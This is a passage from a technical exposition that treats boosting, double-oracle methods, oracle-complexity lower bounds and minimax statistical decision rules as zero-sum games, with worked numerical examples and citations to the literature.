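If the right label gets a share p of the vote, the margin is 2p − 1, so the largest minimum margin any vote can achieve is 2v − 1, which is the game's value v rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Weak learning guarantees that this margin is at least 2g. Conversely, if some vote has a margin of 2g on every example, then on every weighting some classifier has accuracy of at least 1/2 + g. A training set is therefore weakly learnable exactly when some vote has a positive margin on every example.

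AdaBoost finds a vote that classifies every example correctly, but it does not necessarily find the equilibrium. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, verifies that every margin exceeds g/2 after ln(n)/g² rounds. In the case with 10,000 examples and g = 0.1, every margin is above 0.05 after 922 rounds, although some vote has margins of at least 0.2. A longer run raises AdaBoost's guarantee only to about g, half the possible 2g. Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate guarantees a minimum margin of at least 2g − √(2 ln n/T), which approaches 2g as the number of rounds T grows.

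### Breiman's prediction games

Early experiments showed that AdaBoost often keeps improving on new data after its training error has reached zero. Schapire and colleagues explained this in 1998 by its margins on the training examples, which can keep growing after that point. They proved that large margins imply a low error on new data.

Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, used the game to test the margin explanation. ("Arcing" is Breiman's term for adaptive reweighting and combining.) In this version, one player selects a training example and the other selects a weighted combination of predictors from a finite set. AdaBoost and its relatives are methods for finding good strategies, and Breiman added one that provably converges to the optimal strategy. If margins alone explained performance on new data, this algorithm should do better there than AdaBoost. Breiman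 compared the two empirically and concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

### LPBoost and its worst case

*Linear Programming Boosting via Column Generation* (Demiriz, Bennett and Shawe-Taylor, 2002) describes LPBoost, which applies column generation, the one-sided version of double oracle, to the boosting game. The linear program includes all the examples from the start. After adding each classifier, LPBoost solves the restricted game exactly by finding the example weights that minimise the largest edge among the classifiers found so far.

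LPBoost also uses the bounds from best responses to decide when to stop. It stops when the smallest edge the weak learner has returned so far is within a tolerance δ of the restricted game's value.

LPBoost is usually fast in practice, and its votes use few classifiers. But Warmuth, Glocer and Rätsch, in *Boosting Algorithms for Maximizing the Soft Margin*, show that it can need n/2 rounds even for a crude solution. Their construction uses classifiers that return a confidence between −1 and 1 instead of a plain label. With eight examples, there are five of them:

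- The first is right on examples 1–4 and almost completely wrong on examples 5–8.
- Each of the next three is right on only one example, number 5, 6 or 7, and almost completely wrong on the rest.
- The last is almost completely wrong on examples 1–4 and almost completely right on examples 5–8.

The first and last classifiers together have a small positive margin on every example. LPBoost starts with the first one. The linear program then puts all the weight on example 5, whose margin is slightly lower than the others. Under that weighting, the second classifier has an edge of 1 and the last has an edge of 0.99, so the weak learner returns the second. The weight then moves to example 6, and the weak learner again returns another classifier instead of the last. In Warmuth's numerical version, the restricted value rises slowly from −0.98 to −0.96, −0.94 and −0.92, and reaches 0.005 only when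 the last classifier is added.

This resembles double oracle's slow climb in the bigger-number game. With 10,000 examples, such a construction takes 5,000 rounds to reach the useful classifier.

### Entropy regularisation

The trouble comes from putting all the weight on one example when three others are almost as badly off. Warmuth, Glocer and Vishwanathan (2008), in *Entropy Regularized LPBoost*, add a penalty for moving away from equal weights. The example player now minimises

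(largest edge so far) + (1/η) ∑ᵢ D(i) ln(n D(i)).

The sum is the relative entropy between D and the uniform weighting, and η controls how much it matters. In the solution, D(i) is proportional to exp(−ηmᵢ), where mᵢ is the example's margin in the current vote. Examples with nearly equal margins therefore get nearly equal weights. In the eight-example game, equal weights on examples 5–8 would give the second classifier an edge of about −0.47 and the last one an edge of about 0.99. Warmuth, Glocer and Rätsch note that algorithms of this type pick the last classifier right after the first and finish in two rounds.

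Coming within δ of the best margin now takes at most on the order of ln(n)/δ² rounds. The proof is simplest for SoftBoost, a closely related algorithm. Let γ be the smallest edge the weak learner has returned so far. In each round, SoftBoost considers the weightings on which every classifier so far has an edge of at most γ − δ, and picks the one closest to uniform in relative entropy.

1. The newest classifier had an edge of at least γ on the old weighting and has at most γ − δ on the new one. The absolute changes in the weights must therefore add up to at least δ.
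2. By Pinsker's inequality, a change of that size corresponds to a relative entropy of at least δ²/2 between the two weightings.
3. The constraints only get tighter, and a Pythagorean theorem for relative entropy shows that each round moves the weighting at least δ²/2 further from uniform.
4. No weighting of n examples is further than ln n from uniform, so there can be at most about 2 ln(n)/δ² rounds.

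For δ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, this is about 1,840 rounds. With a million examples, it rises to only about 2,760, while LPBoost's worst case rises to 500,000.

This guarantee requires solving a convex program in every round instead of a linear one. A "corrective" version needs less computation per round because it keeps the old voting weights and moves part of the way towards the newest classifier, but it takes more rounds in practice. *Boosting as Frank-Wolfe* (Mitsuboshi, Hatano and Takimoto, 2022) shows that LPBoost and both regularised versions are instances of the Frank-Wolfe method. The entropy term smooths out the kinks that prevented Frank-Wolfe's fast rates from applying to fictitious play. The paper's own algorithm uses LPBoost's update for speed and a Frank-Wolfe step to keep the logarithmic bound, and it ran about as fast as LPBoost in the experiments.

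The choice may matter little on ordinary data. The benchmark *Boosting Revisited* (2025) reports that the entropy-regularised version performs about as well overall as LPBoost and SoftBoost, though its error usually falls faster than SoftBoost's in early rounds.

### How the parts correspond

| Part | Double oracle | AdaBoost | LPBoost | Entropy-regularised LPBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | Best response to the opponent's mixture | Any classifier with weighted accuracy above 1/2 | Classifier with a large edge, ideally the largest | As in LPBoost |
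| Opponent's mixture | Exact solution of the restricted game | Last weights, adjusted for the newest classifier's mistakes | Exact solution of the restricted game | Exponential weights based on current margins |
| Weights on the rules | Recomputed every round | Set once, from each classifier's error | Recomputed every round | Recomputed every round |
| Stopping test | No best response improves on the mixture | Number of rounds chosen in advance | Newest edges within δ of the restricted value | Similar test, allowing for the entropy term |

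LPBoost therefore solves the game, provided that its weak learner returns best responses. AdaBoost also alternates between calling the weak learner and reweighting the examples, but it does not solve the game.

### A vote instead of a draw

A player in a zero-sum game draws one strategy at random from the mixture. Boosting instead uses the mixture as voting weights, so it always gives the same input the same label. With g = 0.1, a classifier drawn from the optimal mixture could mislabel each training example 40% of the time, while the weighted vote labels them all correctly. In the three-example game, a drawn classifier mislabels each example a third of the time.

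The vote combines the weak classifiers into a new classifier, usually one that the weak learner could not have returned. In a mixed strategy, the player instead draws one classifier at random, so the expected payoff is the average of the classifiers' payoffs. The vote is correct whenever more than half of its weight is on the right label, so a game value only slightly above 1/2 is enough for boosting. With a value of 0.51, a player who draws one classifier is guaranteed only a 51% chance of labeling an example correctly.

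Voting can also do worse than drawing a classifier at random by weight. If the classifiers that are right on some example have 45% of the weight, a draw is right 45% of the time and the vote is always wrong. Averaged over examples, though, the vote's error rate is at most twice that of a draw, because at least half the weight is on wrong classifiers whenever the vote is wrong.

In 1995, Freund and Schapire considered an intermediate rule that adds up the votes and then picks the label at random, choosing +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2F(x))). The chance of an error on example i is 1/(1 + exp(2yᵢF(xᵢ))), which is never more than half of exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)). The bound on the training error is therefore half as large as for the plain vote. With g = 0.1, the bound reaches any given value about 35 rounds sooner, though the randomised rule never reaches exactly zero error. The rule also differs from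 drawing a classifier at random, as in the game, because it randomises over labels after all the classifiers have voted.

### An opponent who is only a list

In poker or the checkpoint game, the opponent is a real player with a huge set of strategies. In boosting, the example player is only part of the algorithm's bookkeeping. Its pure strategies are the n training examples, which never change, and the algorithm discards its mixture at the end, so boosting normally needs only one oracle. A second oracle can still save work when there are very many examples. *Linear Programming Boosting by Column and Row Generation* (Hatano and Takimoto, 2009) adds both examples and classifiers to the linear program step by step.

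Some recent methods use a different opponent. In *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025), the opponent chooses a probability distribution over inputs and labels under which every base classifier has nearly the same edge as on the training data. The method then looks for a rule, which may choose labels at random, with the smallest worst-case error. This game is closer to the statistician's game against nature than AdaBoost's is.

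*Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) deals with examples that arrive one at a time, so there is no fixed list to reweight. Earlier online methods run many copies of the weak learner and learn how to combine them, which is the classifier player's side of the game. The new method works from the example player's side and derives the weights from the forecaster's errors. If the average error were large, the weights would be spread over many past examples, and no weak classifier would have an edge on them. The weak-learning assumption rules out such a weighting, so the average error must be small.

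### Success on unseen data

A game solver is finished when the duality gap is small. In boosting, however, the game covers only the training examples, while the goal is low error on new ones. Solving the game more exactly can even increase that error if some labels are wrong, because the example player puts the most weight on the examples that are hardest to fit, which are often the mislabelled ones.

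A common remedy is to cap every example's weight at 1/ν. The example player must then spread its weight over at least ν examples, and the vote maximises the average of the ν smallest margins instead of the single smallest. Warmuth, Glocer and Rätsch tested this on synthetic data with 10% of the labels flipped. As they expected, results on new data were poor when ν was small compared with the number of flipped labels, and stabilised when ν was large enough to allow for them. Results got worse again when ν was very large. The best ν depends on how noisy the labels are, which cannot be determined from the game itself.

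With correct labels, theorists now know how many examples boosting needs. The answer depends on the VC dimension d of the weak learner's classifiers, the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. Larsen and Ritzert proved in 2022 that the best achievable error on new data, if only d and g are known, is of order

d/(ng²) + ln(1/δ)/n,

where δ is now the probability that the guarantee fails. Their algorithm trains on many subsamples, and *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (2026) describes the question as well settled for data that satisfy the weak-learning assumption.

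AdaBoost itself falls slightly short of this rate. Høgsgaard proved in July 2026, with a proof idea that came from conversations with ChatGPT 5.5, that its error is at most of order

d ln(ng²/d)/(ng²) + ln(1/δ)/n.

An earlier lower bound matches this upper bound over a wide range of sample sizes, so the extra logarithm comes from AdaBoost itself rather than from a loose proof. For d = 10, g = 0.1 and a million examples, the logarithm is about 7, which raises the first term from 0.1% to 0.7%, ignoring constants.

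Taking a majority vote of three large-margin voting classifiers removes the logarithm. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) proves that this majority has the optimal expected error. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) gives the first asymptotically tight bound on error in terms of margins when the set of classifiers is finite.

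*Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (da Cunha, Larsen and Zou, October 2026) improved on the rate itself for simple classifiers. Its algorithm draws random samples of size n from the training set, with replacement, runs AdaBoost on each until all the margins are at least a constant times g, and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. The number of samples grows only as ln(n/δ).

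Their bound replaces d/g² with a quantity from the boosting game, the largest number of points for which the weak-learning assumption holds under every possible labelling with an advantage of a constant times g. By the minimax theorem, a vote can label these points in any way while keeping a large margin. This number is at most of order d/g² and can be much smaller.

For decision stumps on k features, da Cunha and colleagues show that the number of examples needed grows as √k/g, up to logarithmic factors, where g is the weak learner's advantage and k is at most of order 1/g². Halving the advantage then roughly doubles the number of examples, whereas the general bound would quadruple it.

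## How many strategies and best responses are needed

A step-by-step method can be measured by the number of strategies in the final mixture, the number of calls to the best-response oracles, and the total computing time. One of these can be small while another is large. In one game, for example, the optimal mixture is a single strategy and one oracle call could find it, yet every algorithm that relies on best responses takes a very long time.

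### Small mixtures by random sampling

An exact optimal mixture can include very many strategies. *The value of random zero-sum games* (2026) cites earlier experiments on games with Gaussian random payoffs, in which the support of the optimal mixture was close to a uniformly random subset of the strategies, which contains half of them on average.

Near-optimal mixtures can be far smaller. Lipton and Young proved in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (1994) that such a mixture's size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of strategies the opponent has. Ingo Althöfer published a similar result the same year.

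Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has N strategies. Take an optimal mixture, which guarantees the value v, draw s strategies from it at random, and play each draw with probability 1/s. (If a strategy comes up twice, it counts twice.)

Against any one opposing strategy, the payoffs of the s draws are independent and have a mean of at least v. By Hoeffding's inequality, their average falls below v − ε with probability at most exp(−2ε²s). The chance that this happens for at least one of the N opposing strategies is therefore at most N exp(−2ε²s), which is less than 1 when

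s > ln N / (2ε²).

So some set of s draws comes within ε of the value against every opposing strategy. With twice as many draws, a random sample fails to do this with probability at most 1/N.

In the checkpoint game on 20 junctions, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an equal mixture of about 8,700 checkpoint placements is within 0.05 of optimal against all 6.6 × 10¹⁸ routes. Squaring the number of routes would only double the size of the mixture.

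The proof starts from an optimal mixture, so finding one requires another method, such as averaging the oracle player's best responses in multiplicative weights. The number of rounds this method needs is the same as the number of draws in the proof.

Many games need far fewer strategies. In the string-guessing game with k = 30, the formula gives about 4,200 strings for ε = 0.05. But a player who picks one of 20 strings at random loses to a guesser at most 5% of the time, which is within ε of the game's value of about one in a billion. Many more strings are needed if the error is relative. To stay within a factor of 1.5 of the value, the player can't give any string more than 1.5 times its equal share, so the mixture must include at least two-thirds of all the strings.

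### Games that need nearly that many

Klein and Young prove in *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* that the sampling bound is close to the smallest possible number in some games. They fill the payoff matrix with random zeros and ones, making each entry 1 with probability p < 1/2. If both players have many strategies, the value is close to p, because either player can mix uniformly and the random entries average out.

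Suppose the player who wants ones chooses only s strategies. Each of the N opposing strategies then faces s random payoffs, and some face unusually few ones. If s is small, there are many of these, and an opponent who mixes equally over them keeps the average payoff of each of the s strategies well below p. The chance that the average of s random payoffs falls ε below p is roughly exp(−cε²s) for some constant c, so such averages are common among the N opposing strategies until s reaches the order of ln N/ε². This reverses the sampling calculation. For s below that order, a single random matrix very probably contains such an opposing mix for every possible choice of s strategies.

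Klein and Young state the theorem for relative error. For every δ between 0 and 1/2 there is a constant c > 0 such that, for some games with a value of order p, every mixture within a factor of 1 + ε of the value has a support of at least

c · min(ln N/(pε²), N^(1/2−δ), n),

where n is the number of the player's own strategies and ε is below 1/10. The constants are poor. For p near 1/2, the proven minimum is more than 2,000 times smaller than the sampling bound, so the theorem is informative about how the number grows but of little use for any particular game.

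### A minimum number of best responses

If an algorithm builds its mixture from best responses, each call adds at most one strategy, so the number of calls cannot be much smaller than the support. Klein and Young conclude that on some games every such algorithm, including double oracle, fictitious play, column generation and Benders decomposition, needs at least as many calls as their bound on the support. This also holds for randomised algorithms that must never be wrong. It holds for algorithms designed to tolerate approximate oracles too, because they must also work with exact ones.

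The number of rounds that multiplicative weights needs is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, as long as it stays below about √N. The same is true of the ln(n)/δ² rounds that entropy-regularised LPBoost needs.

Faster methods have to do something other than collect best responses. With optimistic updates the gap falls as 1/T, but both players give positive probability to all their strategies from the first round. Other methods solve a harder problem in each round than finding a best response. Daniel Bienstock and Garud Iyengar's method, for example, solves a quadratic program and needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Each round takes more computation, and Klein and Young note that for several of these methods the total running time grows faster with the size of the problem.

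### A contest of height

These counts leave out the work of preparing the calls, which *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) includes. In its model, two players have N strategies each. A player can look up any payoff in one step, and a best-response oracle also answers in one step, however hard its problem is. But a player must give the oracle a mixture as a list of strategies and probabilities, and writing each entry takes a step.

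In their hard game, the strategies are the N = 2ᵈ strings of d binary digits, and two strings are neighbours if they differ in one digit. A hidden function assigns each string a whole number as its height, and every string except the highest, called the summit, has a higher neighbour. Each player picks a string, and the player with the higher string wins. The same player always wins ties below the summit. If both pick the summit, the payoff is 1/4 when its height is even and 3/4 when it is odd.

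Both players should pick the summit, so the value is 1/4 or 3/4, depending on whether the summit's height is even or odd. An estimate of the value with an error below 1/4 is therefore enough to determine whether the height is even or odd.

The oracles' answers reveal very little about where the summit is. Any string higher than everything in a mixture always wins against that mixture. If the mixture leaves out the summit, its highest string has a higher neighbour, so the oracle can always answer with that neighbour. The players therefore learn no more than a climber who checks the d neighbours of each string visited.

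David Aldous studied this climbing problem in 1983, and Scott Aaronson improved the bound in 2006. In the worst case, even a randomised method must look up on the order of 2^(d/2)/d² heights to determine with probability above 2/3 whether the summit's height is odd or even. Each listed string reveals at most d + 1 heights, so solving the game takes at least on the order of √N/(log N)³ steps. For N = 2¹⁰⁰ this is about a billion, ignoring constants.

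Double oracle has to work its way up through the numbers in a similar way in the bigger-number game, but Hazan and Koren's bound applies to every algorithm that uses only payoffs and best responses.

### Few rounds, many steps

Multiplicative weights needs few rounds, but this does not contradict the bound, because every round involves all N weights and the other player's oracle has to receive all N probabilities. In the contest of height, a single call with the uniform mixture over all the strings would be enough. That mixture includes the summit, so the best response to it is the summit, but writing the mixture down takes N steps.

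A method that Aldous pointed out is much faster. Look at √N random strings and start from the highest. On average about √N strings are higher still, and every best response moves to one of them, so the climb takes at most about √N further steps. With 2⁴⁰ strings, or about 10¹², the costs are roughly as follows:

| Method | Best responses | Steps in total |
|---|---|---|
| One call against the uniform mixture | 1 | 10¹² |
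| Multiplicative weights, gap of 0.05 | 5,500 | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Random guesses, then climbing | up to about 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁶ |

The method with the most oracle calls takes by far the least time.

Hazan and Koren turn it into an algorithm for all games. Their version of a climb is the sequence of leaders, the strategies that have had the best record at some point. A player samples about √N strategies, one of which is probably among the last √N leaders. One subroutine does nearly as well as that strategy until the strategy leads for the last time, and another keeps track of the few leaders that follow. If both players do this, the duality gap falls to ε in about √N/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors. Without best-response oracles, the number of steps must grow in proportion to N.

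However, the proven constants are large. For a gap of 0.05, the guarantee is better than that of multiplicative weights only when each player has tens of trillions of strategies.

### Oracles that accept a random bonus

The bound assumes that a player can describe a mixture only by listing its strategies. Many real oracles accept a shorter description. In the robot's game, for example, the shortest-path search needs only the penalty that the adversary's mixture gives each cell. When payoffs have this kind of structure, a rule called follow the perturbed leader can avoid the dependence on √N. The rule is fictitious play with noise. The player adds random bonuses to the strategies' total past payoffs and plays the strategy with the highest result.

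*Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle* (Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan, 2019) extends the rule to strategies that are points w in a bounded region of d-dimensional space. Payoffs must be bounded and not change too steeply with w, but they can have many peaks. The oracle receives the opponent's past moves and a random vector σ, whose d coordinates are independent exponential random variables. It returns the point w that maximizes the total payoff against those moves plus σ·w.

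The noise works by preventing large jumps from one round to the next. In one dimension, let G be the most a payoff can change per unit of movement, and let D be the width of the region. Consider the best point before the latest round and the best point after it. If σ increases by 2G, both points end up at least as high as the higher one was before. But when the exponential distribution is wide, adding 2G to σ hardly changes its distribution, so the two points must already be close on average. Their expected distance is at most 2ηGD, where 1/η is the mean of σ. A smaller η makes the player steadier, but it also makes the bonuses larger and the choices worse, so η has to balance the two effects.

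If both players use this rule, they reach an equilibrium within ε after poly(d)/ε³ rounds, where poly(d) is a polynomial in d. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, improve the average regret to the order of d^(3/2)/√T for fixed D and G, which means about d³/ε² rounds. The oracle can be inexact, but to keep the same rate, its error must be at most of order 1/√T, plus a term of order 1/T times the total size of the noise. They also prove that the randomness is essential in this setting, because an opponent who can predict the player's choice can keep the average regret from vanishing.

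The strings in the contest of height are the corners of a d-dimensional cube, so these results cover it. For d = 100 and ε = 0.05, d³/ε² is about 4 × 10⁸, while √N/ε² is about 4.5 × 10¹⁷. As Agarwal and colleagues explain, this does not contradict the lower bound, because Hazan and Koren's oracle does not accept a bonus. With a bonus, a distant string may be better than every neighbour of the listed strings, so checking neighbours is no longer enough for the oracle to answer.

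Adding a linear term to an already difficult objective can make it much harder to optimise. In the contest of height, the plain oracle needs to look up only a few heights. If the oracle with a bonus also needed only a few, the two together would violate Aaronson's bound. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the linear term should not make optimisation much harder, which is plausible for numerical optimisation.

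Restricting the opponent can also reduce the number of steps needed. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which a learner picks a classifier and the opponent picks a distribution over inputs that makes each input at most K times as likely as under a fixed base distribution. With one oracle call per round, the average regret falls below ε after about dK/ε² rounds, where d is now the VC dimension of the classifiers. Any method that must choose its classifier before seeing the input takes at least about √K steps. If the base distribution is uniform over N inputs and K = N, the opponent is unrestricted and the lower bound is √N again. Boosting with example weights capped at 1/ν puts the same restriction on the example player, with K = n/ν.

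### Games without long ladders

Sampling and multiplicative weights both need at least one player to have finitely many strategies. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) allows both players to have infinitely many. It requires a finite Littlestone dimension instead of the continuity that Adam and colleagues assume for double oracle.

Suppose a learner labels inputs one at a time and sees the right label after each guess, and some classifier in a known class is always right. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the number of mistakes that the worst sequence forces on the best learner. For N classifiers, it is at most log₂ N, because a learner who follows the majority of the classifiers that have been right so far eliminates at least half of them with each mistake. In a game with payoffs of 0 and 1, each strategy of one player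 labels every strategy of the other with the payoff, so a player's set of strategies also has a Littlestone dimension.

A finite dimension limits the length of ladders. A ladder is a pair of strategy sequences, f₁, …, fₘ for one player and x₁, …, xₘ for the other, such that fᵢ beats xⱼ exactly when i ≤ j. The bigger-number game is essentially one long ladder. If players could choose any whole number, the ladder would never end and there would be no equilibrium, because for any mixture there is a number large enough to beat it almost every time.

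The algorithm is a variant of double oracle in which the players take turns. On each turn, as in anytime double oracle, a player approximately solves the game in which the opponent may use only listed strategies but the player may use any, then adds the strategies from the solution. The turn counts as progress only if it improves the restricted value by a fixed fraction of ε. A long series of such improvements would form a ladder of mixtures, and Assos and colleagues also bound the length of these ladders.

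If payoffs are either 0 or 1 and the Littlestone dimension is L, the algorithm gets within order ε of equilibrium in at most about C^(L/ε²) rounds, where C is a universal constant. Round t takes on the order of log(t)/ε² best responses. If payoffs can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the bound has the same form but replaces L with the sequential fat-shattering dimension, a version of L for real-valued functions.

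With L = 5 and ε = 0.1 the exponent is 500, so the theorem guarantees that the algorithm stops but gives no useful estimate of when. Methods based on best responses cannot avoid some exponential dependence on L, because in the contest of height, L is at most log₂ N, so √N is at least 2^(L/2). Older methods need only a number of rounds polynomial in L, but in every round they compute Littlestone dimensions, which are hard even to approximate. Assos and colleagues prefer an oracle that people can build, and they note that their algorithm often stops long before the worst-case bound.

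### Good strategies that stand out

A much better bound is possible when a few strategies are clearly better than the rest. In Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, a player has N strategies and an unknown set R of r good ones. The payoff matrix has the form

A = A₀ + ρA₁, with 0 < ρ < 1.

A₀ has 1s in the rows in R and 0s elsewhere, and the entries of A₁ can be any numbers between 0 and 1. A strategy in R therefore earns at least 1 whatever the opponent does, and any other strategy earns at most ρ. The motivating example is a debate between language models, where few possible strings of text are relevant, grammatical arguments.

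Every best response belongs to R, whatever mixture the opponent uses, so a player can add at most r new best responses to a list. Suppose both players have such sets, of sizes r₁ and r₂, and every strategy in a player's set does better than every strategy outside it against any opposing strategy. Ordinary double oracle then adds at most r₁ + r₂ strategies before it stops, even if the full game has 10¹⁸ strategies.

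Buzaglo and colleagues also consider games that are not zero-sum, so they aim for low swap regret, which is a stronger guarantee than low regret. Swap regret measures how much a player would have gained by replacing each strategy, whenever it was played, with some other fixed strategy. If all players have low swap regret, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' random choices may depend on each other. The algorithm restarts a swap-regret method whenever the list grows, and its total swap regret is of order √(T r³ log r). Ignoring constants, reaching an average of 0.05 per round with r = 10 takes about 920,000 rounds.

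When there is no hidden set, the same algorithm has ordinary regret of at most order √(T log N). This bound requires an oracle that adds a separate random bonus to each of the N strategies and still answers in one step, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' oracle takes only d random numbers.

Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on R may be too restrictive outside settings like debate, because it requires a good strategy to be good against every opponent. The contest of height does not satisfy the condition, even though its solution is a single string, because against a low string the summit earns no more than any other string higher than the low one.

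## Statistical decision rules that are minimax against nature

The example with rules A and B took the two rules and their risks as given. In a real problem, a decision rule assigns an action to every possible set of data, and there are usually far too many rules to list. Even with ten yes-or-no observations and two actions, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, or about 10³⁰⁸. But the statistician's best response is often easy to compute, so this game suits methods that build a mixture step by step.

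### Priors as mixed strategies

Nature's pure strategies are the possible values of an unknown parameter θ, such as a drug's success rate. The statistician picks a rule d that turns data into an action. The data come from a distribution that depends on θ, and the action has a loss. The payoff to nature is the risk R(d, θ), the loss averaged over the data that θ might produce. Abraham Wald developed this view of statistics in the 1940s.

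A mixed strategy for nature is a prior distribution over θ. A rule's average risk under the prior is its Bayes risk, and the statistician's best response is a Bayes rule, which minimises the Bayes risk. This risk is a sum with one term for each possible set of data, and each term depends only on the action the rule takes on those data. The statistician can therefore find a Bayes rule without comparing whole rules, by choosing the action with the lowest expected loss given each set of data. For squared error, that action is the posterior mean, the average of θ after updating the prior on the data.

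Nature's optimal mixture is the least favourable prior, which is the prior with the highest Bayes risk (the lowest average risk that any rule can achieve under that prior). If the minimax theorem holds for the game, a minimax rule is a best response to this prior. Wald proved the theorem for a broad class of problems with bounded losses and a compact (closed and bounded) parameter set. Lehmann (1952), in *On the Existence of Least Favorable Distributions*, showed that when there are finitely many decisions, as in hypothesis testing, a least favourable prior exists under a much weaker condition than compactness.

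Nature's best response is the parameter at which the current rule has the highest risk. Finding it is usually the harder search, because the risk can have many peaks as θ varies. Most methods use a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

Economists often replace risk with regret, which here means the gap, in a given state of the world θ, between what the rule achieves and what someone who knew θ could achieve. It does not involve repeated rounds. Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, explain that maximising the worst expected outcome often gives no guidance. If nature can make every treatment fail, all rules have the same worst case. Regret in that state is zero, because no choice would have helped, so to cause regret nature has to pick a state where the choice of treatment matters.

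### A third rule

Suppose the statistician with rules A and B searches for a best response to the prior (1/2, 1/2) and finds a third rule, C:

| | Risk in state 1 | Risk in state 2 | Bayes risk, prior (1/2, 1/2) | Bayes risk, prior (1/3, 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.367 |
| Rule B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.267 |
| Rule C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.267 |

C has a Bayes risk of 0.25, which is lower than the value of the game with only A and B, 0.30, so the statistician adds C. If C is the best response among all possible rules, the value of the full game is between 0.25 and 0.30.

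The next step is to solve the game with three rules. If the statistician plays C with probability q and B otherwise, the risk is 0.4 − 0.2q in state 1 and 0.2 + 0.1q in state 2. These risks are equal, at about 0.267, when q = 2/3. Nature's new mixture is (1/3, 2/3). Under this prior, B and C have the same Bayes risk and A has a higher one, so the statistician stops using A. The statistician then looks for a best response to the new prior. If no rule has a Bayes risk below 0.267, the mixture of B and C is minimax.

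### Adding parameters to the prior

The first iterative methods for such problems built up nature's mixture. They keep a short list of parameter values and repeat three steps:

1. Find the least favourable prior on the list and its Bayes rule.
2. Search all parameter values for those at which this rule's risk is highest.
3. If the highest risk equals the Bayes risk, stop. Otherwise, add those values to the list.

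This is the one-sided version of double oracle, in which the statistician can respond with any rule. The minimax risk lies between the Bayes risk in step 1 and the highest risk in step 2.

For example, suppose a statistician sees one toss of a coin and estimates θ, its unknown probability of heads, under squared-error loss. If the list of values for θ starts with 0 and 1, a single toss reveals which is true, so the Bayes rule guesses 0 after tails and 1 after heads, with a Bayes risk of zero. But the rule's risk at other values is θ(1 − θ), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at θ = 1/2. After 1/2 is added to the list, the least favourable prior gives 0, 1/2 and 1 the probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The Bayes rule then guesses 1/4 after tails and 3/4 after heads. Its risk is 1/16 for every θ, so it is minimax and the procedure stops.

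*Two Iterative Algorithms for Finding Minimax Solutions* (Chang and Davisson, 1990) uses this problem to compare a growing list with one of fixed size, in which new values replace the least probable old ones. On this problem, the fixed-size list fails if it can hold only two values but works if it can hold three.

Nelson had proved in 1966 that methods of this kind converge to a least favourable prior. He improved a prior by mixing it with a less favourable one, such as a point mass at a parameter where the current Bayes rule does badly. This resembles one side of fictitious play, with a variable step size. Chang and Davisson objected that Nelson had not given a constructive scheme, and supplied one that chooses the step by comparing the Bayes risks of the resulting mixtures. They also assumed that the Bayes rule is essentially unique, which ensures that a small enough step towards the worst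 parameter raises the Bayes risk. The method therefore cannot get stuck at a tie the way greedy fictitious play did in rock-paper-scissors.

In 1987 Kempthorne independently proposed a similar algorithm for problems with a single unknown parameter. It also removes values from the list, which saves work. Under certain regularity conditions, the least favourable prior in such problems gives positive probability to only finitely many values, so a finite list can be enough.

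Luedtke, Carone and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to learn from data* that nobody has established how fast either algorithm converges or how good its answer is after a given number of rounds. Both algorithms also need a new Bayes rule in every round, which Kempthorne found takes an extremely large amount of computation for large parameter spaces, even in one dimension. In a simple example by Luedtke and colleagues, the number of values in the least favourable prior grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

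Schafer and Stark (2007), in *Constructing Confidence Regions of Optimal Expected Size*, look for confidence regions that are as small as possible in the worst case, and apply them to cosmological parameters estimated from the cosmic microwave background. They use fictitious play to solve the game on a given list of strategies, and suggest Nelson's procedure for extending the list.

### Letting nature learn while the statistician responds

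Recent methods come with bounds on the error after a given number of rounds. The difficulty is that the statistician's rules form an infinite-dimensional set, while most regret bounds grow with the dimension. Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning*, avoid this by letting the statistician move second. A player who responds to a known prior has no regret, so only nature needs a learning rule. Each round has two steps:

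1. Nature picks a point by follow the perturbed leader, with a random bonus of σ·θ for each θ. The distribution of that point over all draws of σ is the prior for the round.
2. The statistician responds with the Bayes rule for that prior.

After T rounds, the statistician draws one of the T Bayes rules at random, and the average of the priors is approximately least favourable. If θ has k dimensions and the risk does not change too steeply with θ, the worst-case risk of this randomised rule exceeds the minimax risk by at most order k^(3/2)/√T, plus terms for errors in the two searches.

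In their main test, the statistician observes a vector θ with independent normal noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, knows that its length is at most B, and estimates it with squared error. The problem looks the same after any rotation, so nature only has to choose the length of θ, and a one-dimensional grid is enough. The worst-case risks in ten dimensions were:

| Estimator | B = √10 | B = 1.5√10 | B = 2√10 |
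|---|---|---|---|
| The observation itself | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| James–Stein (shrinks the observation towards zero) | 6.10 | 7.93 | 8.73 |
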